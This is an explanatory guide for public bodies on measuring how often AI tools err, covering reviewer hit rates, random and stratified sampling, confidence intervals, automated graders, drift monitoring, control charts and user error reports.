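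The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is the hit rate, H. The share of true statements wrongly flagged is the false-alarm rate, FA. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* combines them into one measure of how well a person tells true from false:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person flags true and false statements equally often, and a higher d′ means they distinguish the two better. Because d′ has no finite value if someone catches everything or raises no false alarms, analysts first add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 errors has an H of 14.5/21, or about 0.69.

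Suppose three reviewers each check 100 statements, of which 20 are false.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | True statements flagged, of 80 | Statements judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 14 | 4 | 90% | 2.1 |
| Tom | 18 | 24 | 74% | 1.7 |
| Carol | 6 | 0 | 86% | 2.0 |

Tom catches the most errors, but he also queries nearly a third of the true statements, so his colleagues would soon stop taking his queries seriously. He needs more practice. Carol tells true from false almost as well as Asha but queries a statement only when she is certain. She probably needs permission to query more readily, and another lecture on hallucination would not help her much.

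The overall share of correct judgements does not show this difference. Someone who approved everything without reading it would score 80%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports more generally that two ways of presenting AI support can produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people demand, and that expertise does not protect against this effect.

How readily Carol should speak up depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* implies that a reviewer should query a statement when the odds that it is false exceed the loss from a needless query divided by the loss from a missed error. If a query takes 3 minutes and a missed error in a care file loses 300, the reviewer should query anything with more than about a 1% chance of being false, which in practice means everything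 the file doesn't clearly support. If a missed error in a team's meeting notes loses only 6 minutes, the threshold rises to a one-in-three chance.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of one person's hit rate. Asha caught 14 errors out of 20, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. It is better to pool a whole team's results and break them down by kind of error. Asha, for example, might have caught all 12 altered dates and names but only 2 of the 8 plausible inventions, in which case the team would know to practise spotting inventions. Omissions need a separate count, because reviewers have no statement to flag. The tester removes important facts from some summaries and records how many the reviewers ask to restore.

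Planted errors also tend to be more common in tests than real errors are in live work. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 statements in live work are false. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Asha would catch 7 errors and query about 50 true statements. After weeks in which seven out of eight queries are needless, she may well start to query fewer statements. The test therefore probably overstates the share of errors she would catch in live work. But anyone who estimates a tool's error rate from human checks needs to know how many errors the checkers miss, and planting errors is the most direct way to measure that.

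### Changing the work

Changes to how people work have better experimental support than training, although most of it also comes from medicine.

The simplest change is to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first, according to Columbia DBMI. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, also cites evidence that asking for a preliminary decision can help. Reviewers checking documents already do this, because the procedure starts with the source. For a judgement such as how urgent a repair is, the official can write down a rating before the software shows its own.

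Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects reviewers. Every physician in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues did this, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. An institution can also keep the human and AI judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI's advice with combining independent human and AI judgements, and argues that the latter improves accuracy. An office could accept the urgency rating when the official and the software agree, and send disagreements to a second official. This wouldn't catch cases where both make the same mistake.

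Warnings about particular outputs can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

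This is a real gain from a small change, though we can't tell from the trial which part of the warning produced it. The result also weakens the case against using one AI to check another. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If the models share a mistake and give it a green light, a reviewer could become less careful. A public body should test such ratings on errors its own tool has made before relying on them.

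A second reader helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. Now suppose half the errors are easy and each reader catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%. Each reader still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%. The second reader should work without seeing the first reader's marks. It may be even better to divide the job, with one person checking the draft's claims against the source and the other checking the source for anything the draft leaves out.

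When two people review the same output, each can also come to rely on the other to check it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, eleven participants said that thinking critically about the output was not part of their job, and one left another part of the team to check marketing copy. Each reviewer should sign for specific checks.

Workload limits have the least direct evidence, but they address a complaint that reviewers make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who must approve too many outputs one by one end up rubber-stamping them. It also recommends that overriding the machine not harm a reviewer's career, which is hard to achieve if managers rank reviewers by how many documents they approve per hour.

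An institution can plant errors in documents to find out how long its staff can check them before they start to miss more. Suppose a team of ten catches 70 of 100 planted errors in its first hour of checking and 45 of 100 in its third. Shuffling the documents beforehand would rule out the possibility that the later ones were harder. The manager could then limit checking to two hours at a stretch and test again.

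## Measuring error rates by sampling

Checking a few hundred randomly chosen outputs can show roughly how often a tool errs across tens of thousands. Managers can then compare that error rate with a limit they have set or with the error rate of staff working without the tool. They may also need the figure to justify checking less. Under the ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025), which covers staff at the UK's data protection regulator, a person should review every output unless an internal board agrees otherwise, for example because the impact is low. A board can't sensibly agree to less review without some idea of the error rate.

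### Defining an error

Scorers need a written standard before they open the first output. For case summaries, a council might use three grades:

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | It could change a decision or leave someone at risk | The summary omits a pan left on the heat overnight |
| Moderate | It would mislead a reader, probably without harm | The summary gives the wrong month for a routine visit |
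| Minor | It would not mislead a reader | The summary misspells a street name |

Each summary gets the grade of its worst error, so a summary with four small errors counts once. The council decides which grades count towards the error rate. In the examples below, a summary counts as wrong if it contains a serious or moderate error.

If the standard is vague, the rate depends heavily on who applies it. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team each judged, for 90 items, whether research had "substantially resolved" a question. The non-expert was more generous, partly because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical to be. The paper recommends always naming the rater when quoting a rate.

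### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from a complete list of the period's outputs. A council usually has two such lists, and they give different error rates. The tool's log contains the raw drafts and shows how often the tool errs, while the case files show the errors that remain after staff have made corrections. A council that samples only the files may think the tool is more accurate than it is, because social workers have already corrected some of its errors. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* warns that a low recorded error count means little if nobody counts these corrections. Sampling both lists avoids the problem. If 8% of raw drafts and 2% of filed summaries are wrong, staff are fixing about three in four of the faulty drafts.

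Someone outside the team that runs the tool should number the outputs and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check. Taking the first 300 of the month is easier, but they may all come from the week before a new intake of cases. The total number of outputs hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate, so 300 outputs drawn from 200,000 give nearly the same precision as 300 drawn from 20,000.

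### Scoring part of the sample twice

Two people should score some of the same outputs without conferring. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for example, one expert scored a random sample of 320 chatbot responses, and a second scored 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels.

Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Imagine that two scorers each mark 7 of 100 summaries as wrong but have only 4 of them in common. They gave the same verdict on 94 summaries, mostly because nearly all the summaries were fine. Cohen's kappa, written κ, adjusts for the agreement one would expect by chance:

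$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.54$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each marked 7% of summaries at random would agree on about 87% of them, so $p_e$ is 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.87. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Careful reviewers can still have a low kappa, because agreement also depends on the texts and on what the reviewers are asked to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support from chatbots reached a kappa of 0.80 on one quality, "Soothe", and 0.40 on another, "Endorse".

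*Thomson* (2026), which includes a guide to working with expert annotators, recommends scoring independently first and then discussing selected disagreements. The council's two scorers would discuss the six summaries they scored differently. If they had read the standard differently, someone should rewrite it and they should score again. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements. Using fewer grades may also help. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, agreement between the expert and an automated grader on one measure rose to a kappa of 0.67 after the researchers merged four categories into two.

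### From a count to an interval

If the scorers find 6 wrong summaries in a sample of 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but another sample of 300 would probably give a different count. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. The method used to calculate it should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of samples.

Many people use the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

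$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 6 errors in 300, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated data and found that with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If the scorers find no errors, the interval shrinks to exactly zero, as if the tool were certain never to make one.

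Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

If a council checks a random sample of 300 AI-generated summaries and finds errors in 6, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's error rate runs from 0.9% to 4.3% (Wilson method). The council can therefore say that the tool probably gets fewer than one summary in 20 wrong, but not that it meets a limit of 3%.

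Halving the width of an interval requires checking about four times as many outputs. At an error rate near 3%, a margin of two percentage points either way needs about 280 summaries, and a margin of one point needs about 1,100. If each summary takes 12 minutes to check, the smaller sample takes about 56 hours and the larger about 220.

These formulas also assume that each output is drawn independently. Answers from one chatbot conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so 60 whole conversations of five answers each give the reviewer less information than 300 answers picked individually. If the correlation within conversations is 0.2, the 300 answers give only as much information as about 300 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) = 167 individually picked answers. The simplest approach is to draw individual answers from the full list and read the rest of each conversation only for context.

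### When the sample contains no errors

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, each random draw has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right. The chance that all *n* draws are right is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 contains no error with probability

$$(1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of such samples would look perfect.

The same expression gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample. One looks for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 outputs,

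$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

Finding no errors in 300 summaries puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate near 1%. Software that reports a two-sided interval will show a slightly higher limit, about 1.2%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit for an error-free sample of *n* outputs is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of operations with no complications. The rule is just as useful to a manager told that a pilot of 50 letters produced no errors, since the true rate could still be about 6%.

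### Sampling high-stakes outputs more heavily

A council's tool writes 20,000 summaries a year, 18,000 routine and 2,000 high-stakes. A plain random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 high-stakes summaries. If 5 of those were wrong, the confidence interval for that group's error rate would run from about 4% to 18%, too wide to be much use. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate random sample from each group, or stratum.

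| | Routine | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the year | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of all summaries | 90% | 10% |
| Sampled | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Error rate | 2% | 8% |
| 95% interval | 0.9% to 4.3% | 5.4% to 11.6% |

To get the overall rate, the council weights each group's rate by its share of all summaries:

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 2.6\%$$

Pooling the two samples gives 30 wrong summaries out of 600, or 5%. This is nearly double the correct estimate, because high-stakes summaries make up half the pooled sample but only a tenth of all summaries.

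The two intervals combine in a similar way. Their upper limits are 2.3 and 3.6 points above the estimates. Multiplying these distances by 0.9 and 0.1, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root gives about 2.1 points, so the overall upper limit is 4.7%. The same calculation for the lower limits gives an overall lower limit of 1.6%.

A council should report error rates for high-stakes cases and other cases separately as well as together. Otherwise, readers might find the overall rate of 2.6% tolerable without knowing that about 160 of the year's roughly 520 wrong summaries would be in high-stakes cases.

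### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

All this assumes that the scorers spot every error. If tests with planted errors show that they catch 70%, and they never flag a summary that is right, the observed 2.6% is only 70% of the true rate:

$$\frac{2.6\%}{0.70} \approx 3.7\%$$

The 70% detection rate is itself an estimate. If it came from a test with 100 planted errors, the scorers' actual detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. That would put the true error rate between 3.3% and 4.3%, or higher if the test overstated how well the scorers detect errors.

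False alarms have a large effect because most summaries are correct. If the scorers wrongly flagged 1% of the correct summaries, the true error rate would be (0.026 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or 2.3%, so the correction would lower the measured rate of 2.6% instead of raising it. A second person should therefore confirm every reported error against the source before anyone counts it.

Double scoring also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong summaries both scorers missed. In the earlier example, each scorer marked 7 summaries, with 4 in common. If all ten marked summaries turn out to be wrong, each scorer found 4 of the other's 7, or 57%. That suggests a total of 7 × 7/4 ≈ 12 wrong summaries, including two that neither scorer marked. The real total is probably higher, because both scorers tend to miss the same hard errors.

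### Extending the sample with an automated grader

An automated grader is a model that scores another model's outputs. It could score all 20,000 summaries, but it makes mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right outputs that it passes.

Take a grader that flags 12% of summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways in which an output can get flagged. Either it is wrong and the grader notices, or it is right and the grader raises a false alarm. With θ for the true error rate and *p* for the share flagged,

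$$p = \text{sens} \cdot \theta + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 9.3\%$$

In a batch of 1,000 summaries, for example, about 93 would be wrong, and the grader would flag 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 907 correct summaries, for a total of 120.

The grader's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from outputs that people have also scored, so they are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. In one of its examples, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-scored answers, however many the grader scores. The paper's published code estimates the share of *correct* answers rather than the error rate, so it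 swaps the roles of sensitivity and specificity.

Whether a grader is worth the effort depends on how the council uses it. Suppose people check 400 randomly chosen summaries and find 40 wrong. The grader flags 32 of those 40 and 18 of the 360 correct ones, which gives the sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) above. It then scores another 10,000 summaries and flags 12% of them.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
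|---|---|---|
| Grader's flags, uncorrected | 12.0% | 11.4% to 12.7% |
| 400 human scores, no grader | 10.0% | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| Grader's flags, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 9.3% | 6.1% to 12.8% |
| 400 human scores, adjusted using the grader | 9.7% | 7.5% to 11.9% |
| Human scores for 200 flagged and 200 passed summaries | 9.2% | 7.8% to 12.0% |

The uncorrected error rate has the narrowest interval but is the least trustworthy, because it precisely measures how often the grader flags outputs rather than how often they are wrong. Correcting it gives a wider interval than using human scores alone. The correction is still useful when people can't score a fresh sample. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), one can in principle reuse the grader's sensitivity and specificity for another model's outputs, provided the grader judges both models'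 outputs equally well.

The fourth method starts from the human scores. The grader flagged 12.5% of the 400 summaries that people scored but only 12% of the others, so the 400 probably contained slightly more errors than usual. The estimate therefore comes down a little:

$$10.0\% + 0.6 \times (12.0\% - 12.5\%) = 9.7\%$$

The weight of 0.6 reflects how closely the grader's verdicts track people's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, for any fixed weight, the estimate stays unbiased even if the grader is biased. Here, the estimate is as precise as if people had scored about 720 summaries instead of 400.

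The last method uses the grader only to sort summaries into two strata. If people find 124 of the 200 flagged summaries wrong, and 4 of the 200 passed ones, the weighted rate is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2% = 9.2%. A council should probably start with this method, because it needs only the weighting rule for stratified samples and finds 128 wrong summaries that staff can correct, compared with 40 in the plain sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators first use a grader's scores to organise a simple human sample, and add any further correction only if it proves worthwhile.

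Corrections based on too few human scores can produce impossible error rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity figure rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed people the grader's verdict, which biases them towards agreeing with it. Human scorers should therefore not know which summaries the grader flagged.

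The grader's accuracy may also vary between kinds of output. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, then applied them to 65,704 pairs of comments, including a kind of pair absent from the human-scored set. The paper calls equal accuracy on those pairs a plausible but untested assumption. A council would be making a similar assumption if it measured a grader's accuracy on routine summaries and then trusted it on child protection files.

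### How well graders match experts

Most of the evidence comes from health care. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as graders. In the 13 studies compared on agreement rates, graders matched experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The median kappa across the ten studies that reported one was 0.78. Graders tended to do better on narrow questions. They matched experts 89% of the time when checking facts in hospital summaries, but 73% of the time when judging mental health counselling.

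How often a grader agrees with experts depends heavily on which experts are chosen. One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Another had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, which fell to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. The most common grader was GPT-4o, an old model, so current graders probably do better on the same tasks.

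Other papers report similar figures. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), graders matched the expert majority in about 78% of cases. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people and a panel of graders checked responses for historical revisionism, and the graders matched the human majority 86% of the time. That test used only 30 responses, so the true figure could plausibly be between 70% and 95%.

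Agreement between graders is poor evidence that they are right. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, models agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6, three times what the comparison with people supported. Li and colleagues warn that a grader from the same family as the tool may share its blind spots. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested for favouritism within model families and found none, but choosing a grader from a different developer is an easy precaution.

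Like a human reviewer, a grader can get a high overall score while passing nearly everything. A council buying a grader should therefore ask for the grader's sensitivity and specificity on documents like the council's own, and for the number of wrong outputs used to calculate each figure.

### Targeted checks

Reviewers find more errors per hour when they look where they expect them. They might read every summary that mentions medication, or every chatbot answer about a rule that changed in April. Suppose they check 100 of these chatbot answers and find 15 wrong. The council should correct all 15, but it can't conclude that 15% of all the chatbot's answers are wrong, because the reviewers chose those answers for being risky. It also can't calculate the overall rate from this check, because it doesn't know how many of the unchecked answers are wrong.

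The high-stakes stratum was also chosen deliberately, but every summary within it had the same known chance of selection, and people checked the rest of the list too. Summaries picked on a hunch have no known chance of selection, so the council should log these targeted checks separately from random ones and leave them out of the error rate. If targeted checks reveal a risky topic, the council can make it a separate stratum in the next random sample.

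### How often to sample

Nobody has established how often to check a live tool. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, list the right frequency among the open questions that practitioners raised in workshops and the literature. They also report that practitioners often lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and agreed thresholds for action. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for a tool with moderate stakes:

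| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| First two months | A random sample of 100 outputs a week |
| Normal running | A random sample of 200 a month |
| After a change of model, instructions or source documents | A fixed test set the same day, then a new random sample of 200 |
| After a serious incident | A targeted search for the same fault, then a new random sample of 200 |

A supplier can change a model without telling its customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has stayed the same since May 2024 while the model behind it has changed several times. A council should ask for a dated version and a contractual promise of notice before it changes.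 These measures don't cover everything, because suppliers can also alter filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests, as the paper notes.

Such changes can affect behaviour a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had not changed, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that after a change like that, an old audit no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the audit shows that it is out of date.

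In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" every hour and tracking the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which costs about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 live services this way for more than four months and found changes at several providers, at rates of up to about two per service per year. Many suppliers don't disclose these probabilities, though, and the method doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

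A fixed test set is more informative. The council keeps perhaps 100 past requests, with answers its staff have agreed on, and reruns them whenever something changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this after every change of model or settings, and perhaps quarterly as well, and pausing or rolling back the change if reliability falls materially. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests requiring an update to pass such tests before users see it. The test set won't give the live error rate, because people keep asking new questions. Measuring that rate takes a new random sample, which the council should keep separate from results obtained before the change.

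Small samples can miss a large change in the error rate. If 9 of 300 summaries were wrong before an update and 18 of 300 after it, the rate appears to have doubled, but the difference could still be due to chance.

### Control charts

Plotting each month's error rate on a control chart helps managers tell a real change from ordinary luck. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a worked example from an NHS trust in London, calculates the centre line by dividing all the defects found by all the items checked. The control limits lie three standard errors above and below it:

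$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1 - \bar p)}{n}}$$

For a usual error rate of 3% and monthly samples of 200, the upper limit is 3% + 3.6% = 6.6%. The lower limit would fall below zero, so the chart shows it as zero. A month is outside the limits if 14 or more summaries (at least 7%) are wrong. If the sample size varies, each month needs its own limits.

With a limit of three standard errors, the chart would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years if the tool did not change. But if the true error rate doubled to 6%, each month's sample would have just under a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit, so the council would take about three months on average to detect the increase. That delay may be acceptable for meeting notes but not for care files.

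The software manual *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* shows that the multiple of three is only a default. At two standard errors, the limit falls to 5.4%, or 11 wrong summaries. Each monthly sample then has about a 66% chance of revealing the doubling, with a false alarm roughly every two years. This trade-off is worthwhile for high-stakes outputs, since a false alarm takes only a few days to investigate. A monthly error rate above the limit should start the same inquiry as a serious error report.

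The error rate may change even if the tool hasn't. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that can change after launch, including what users ask, who the users are and the documents the tool searches. Scoring can change too, for instance when a stricter colleague joins the team. Including 20 summaries from an earlier month in each new batch, without telling the scorers which ones they are, would help show whether their standard has changed.

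## Collecting error reports and acting on them

Random samples often miss rare faults, but a person who gets a wrong answer may notice and report it. The public body can then fix the fault and help others who received the same advice.

### Channels for reports

| Channel | What it catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Answers that annoy or please people | No reason given |
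| Report form attached to the output | Specific errors, with the text saved automatically | Every extra field puts some people off |
| Staff contact point | Errors in finished documents, and patterns across several outputs | Staff often no longer have the original output |
| Route to the vendor | Faults that only the vendor can fix | The vendor decides whether to act |
| Public complaints | Harm to people who never used the tool themselves | Complaints come late, and the person may not know that AI was involved |

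Reports from all five channels should go into one list with one owner. Otherwise, three residents could report the same wrong deadline through different channels, and each report would look like an isolated error.

The report form is the most useful of the five. A thumbs-down takes less effort, but it doesn't show what was wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 133 AI summaries of patient records as positive and 75 as negative. Two reviewers then sorted the written comments into 11 categories, including "too long", "confusing information" and "hallucination or erroneous information". A council would need the same kind of detail, because it would handle a long answer very differently from a false one.

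An answer that gets a thumbs-up can also contain an error. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) includes every rating from the pilot of an AI assistant at a Belgian hospital. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had not accurately reproduced the details of an eye operation. Someone should therefore read the comments on positive ratings too.

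### What a report should contain

When someone clicks "report a problem", the software should fill in most of the form by copying the request, the full output, any passages the tool retrieved, the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The person then only needs to choose what is wrong from a short list, add the correct fact if they know it, and tick a box if anyone has already acted on the output. Griot and colleagues offered reasons such as hallucination, irrelevance and omission, with an optional comment.

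A case in England shows why the original request and output matter. West Midlands Police wrote a briefing that helped justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. It cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, then admitted weeks later that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report* adds that Microsoft asked the force for more information but could not replicate the result. If the force had saved the exchange with Copilot, it could probably have identified the source of the error on the first day.

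Saving the exchange also saves any personal data in it. A tenant who reports a wrong answer about rent arrears may have typed her name, her debts and her son's diagnosis. The form should show her what it will send and let her delete parts of it. The council should store her contact details separately from the report, limit who can open the full text, and delete that text after a fixed period, keeping a redacted copy. Vendors should normally get only the redacted copy. The council should find out where a vendor's built-in thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons send the conversation.

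The Belgian hospital completed a data protection impact assessment before launch and ran the assistant on its own servers, so patient data stayed in the building. Few councils could afford to host an assistant themselves, but any council can include the feedback log in its own impact assessment.

### How many people give feedback

Three other studies give comparable figures. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines an assistant built into patient records at a US medical centre. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyses Google's internal coding assistant. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) covers a public chatbot in Germany that answers questions about Parkinson's disease.

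| Study | Tool | Rated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues | Hospital assistant, one-month pilot | 47 of 815 answers | 5.8% |
| Griot and colleagues | The same assistant, hospital-wide | 190 answers | Under 1% |
| Unell and colleagues | Hospital assistant | 1,196 of 74,729 interactions | 1.6% |
| Nam and colleagues | Coding assistant | About 200 of 36,000 turns | 0.6% |
| Lange and colleagues | Public health chatbot | 267 of 2,035 conversations | 13.1% |

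The German figure looks high partly because it counts conversations, which can contain several answers. The rate per message is about 5%. Surveys don't necessarily do better. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists usage data from 641 people but only 45 survey responses for one pilot of the UK government's chatbot.

The people who give feedback also differ from those who don't. At the US medical centre, nurses rated answers more often than most, while doctors in training used the tool a lot but rarely rated its answers. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some physicians complained of false information and missing detail. Together the two groups rejected 20% of the answers they rated. If physicians had rated 40 answers and nurse practitioners 10, and each group had rejected answers at the same rate as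 before, the combined rejection rate would have been more than 70%, with no change in the tool.

### How well ratings track accuracy

User ratings can make a tool look much worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a tool whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good, when the true figure was an estimated 83%. A gap of that size would arise if dissatisfied users were nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from a statistical correction, so it may be some way off.

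User ratings can also make a tool look safer than it is. Users of the German chatbot gave 299 positive ratings out of 337. Two neurologists then reread 100 conversations, drawn at random from the 1,803 that an automated grader had classed as good, and found clinically critical errors in four. One answer recommended an inappropriate drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, an error that a patient asking which drug to take is unlikely to notice. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations would contain a clinically critical error (plausibly between 29 and 177), but only 28 conversations in the whole study received any negative rating.

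*Do No Harm?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 1,000 popular medical chatbots. The numbers of positive and negative reviews had almost no correlation with hallucination scores (between −0.05 and 0.07), but rose almost exactly in line with use, partly because chatbots that are used more get more reviews of every kind. The share of reviews that were negative would have been a fairer test.

Morandi and Viswanathan propose correcting the bias in user ratings by grouping conversations by topic and estimating how readily people rate each group. In their tests, the corrected figures were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw ratings. But they simulated the feedback, and versions of the method without good prior information about users' rating habits were off by 22 to 33 points. Most public bodies would find it easier and safer to have people check a few hundred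 randomly chosen answers.

Long-established reporting systems also miss many incidents. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded known cases of harm. There were 299 such cases among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff often left an event out because they didn't consider it harm. A report form should therefore give examples of what counts as an error, including omissions.

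### Why counts of reports do not measure error rates

The number of errors that people report in a month is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{reported errors} = \text{outputs} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month. Reviewers check a random sample of 600 and find 60 wrong. Users had reported 3 of those 60. The error rate is therefore about 10%, and users report about 5% of errors. The 5% estimate is based on only three reports, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 14%.

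The council can narrow that range if it has checked every report it received and removed duplicates. The sample implies about 1,000 wrong answers in the month, with a plausible range of 780 to 1,270. If 50 confirmed errors remain after the checks, people reported between 4% and 6% of those wrong answers.

Next month the council confirms only 25 reported errors. The log shows that the chatbot again gave 10,000 answers, which still leaves several explanations:

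| | Error rate | Reporting rate | Reported errors | Wrong answers expected in a new sample of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 10% | 5% | 50 | 60 |
| The tool improved | 5% | 5% | 25 | 30 |
| People reported less | 10% | 2.5% | 25 | 60 |
| The tool got worse and people gave up on it | 20% | 1.25% | 25 | 120 |

Distinguishing these cases requires a new sample. The case in the last row is quite possible, because people who expect bad answers may stop reporting them.

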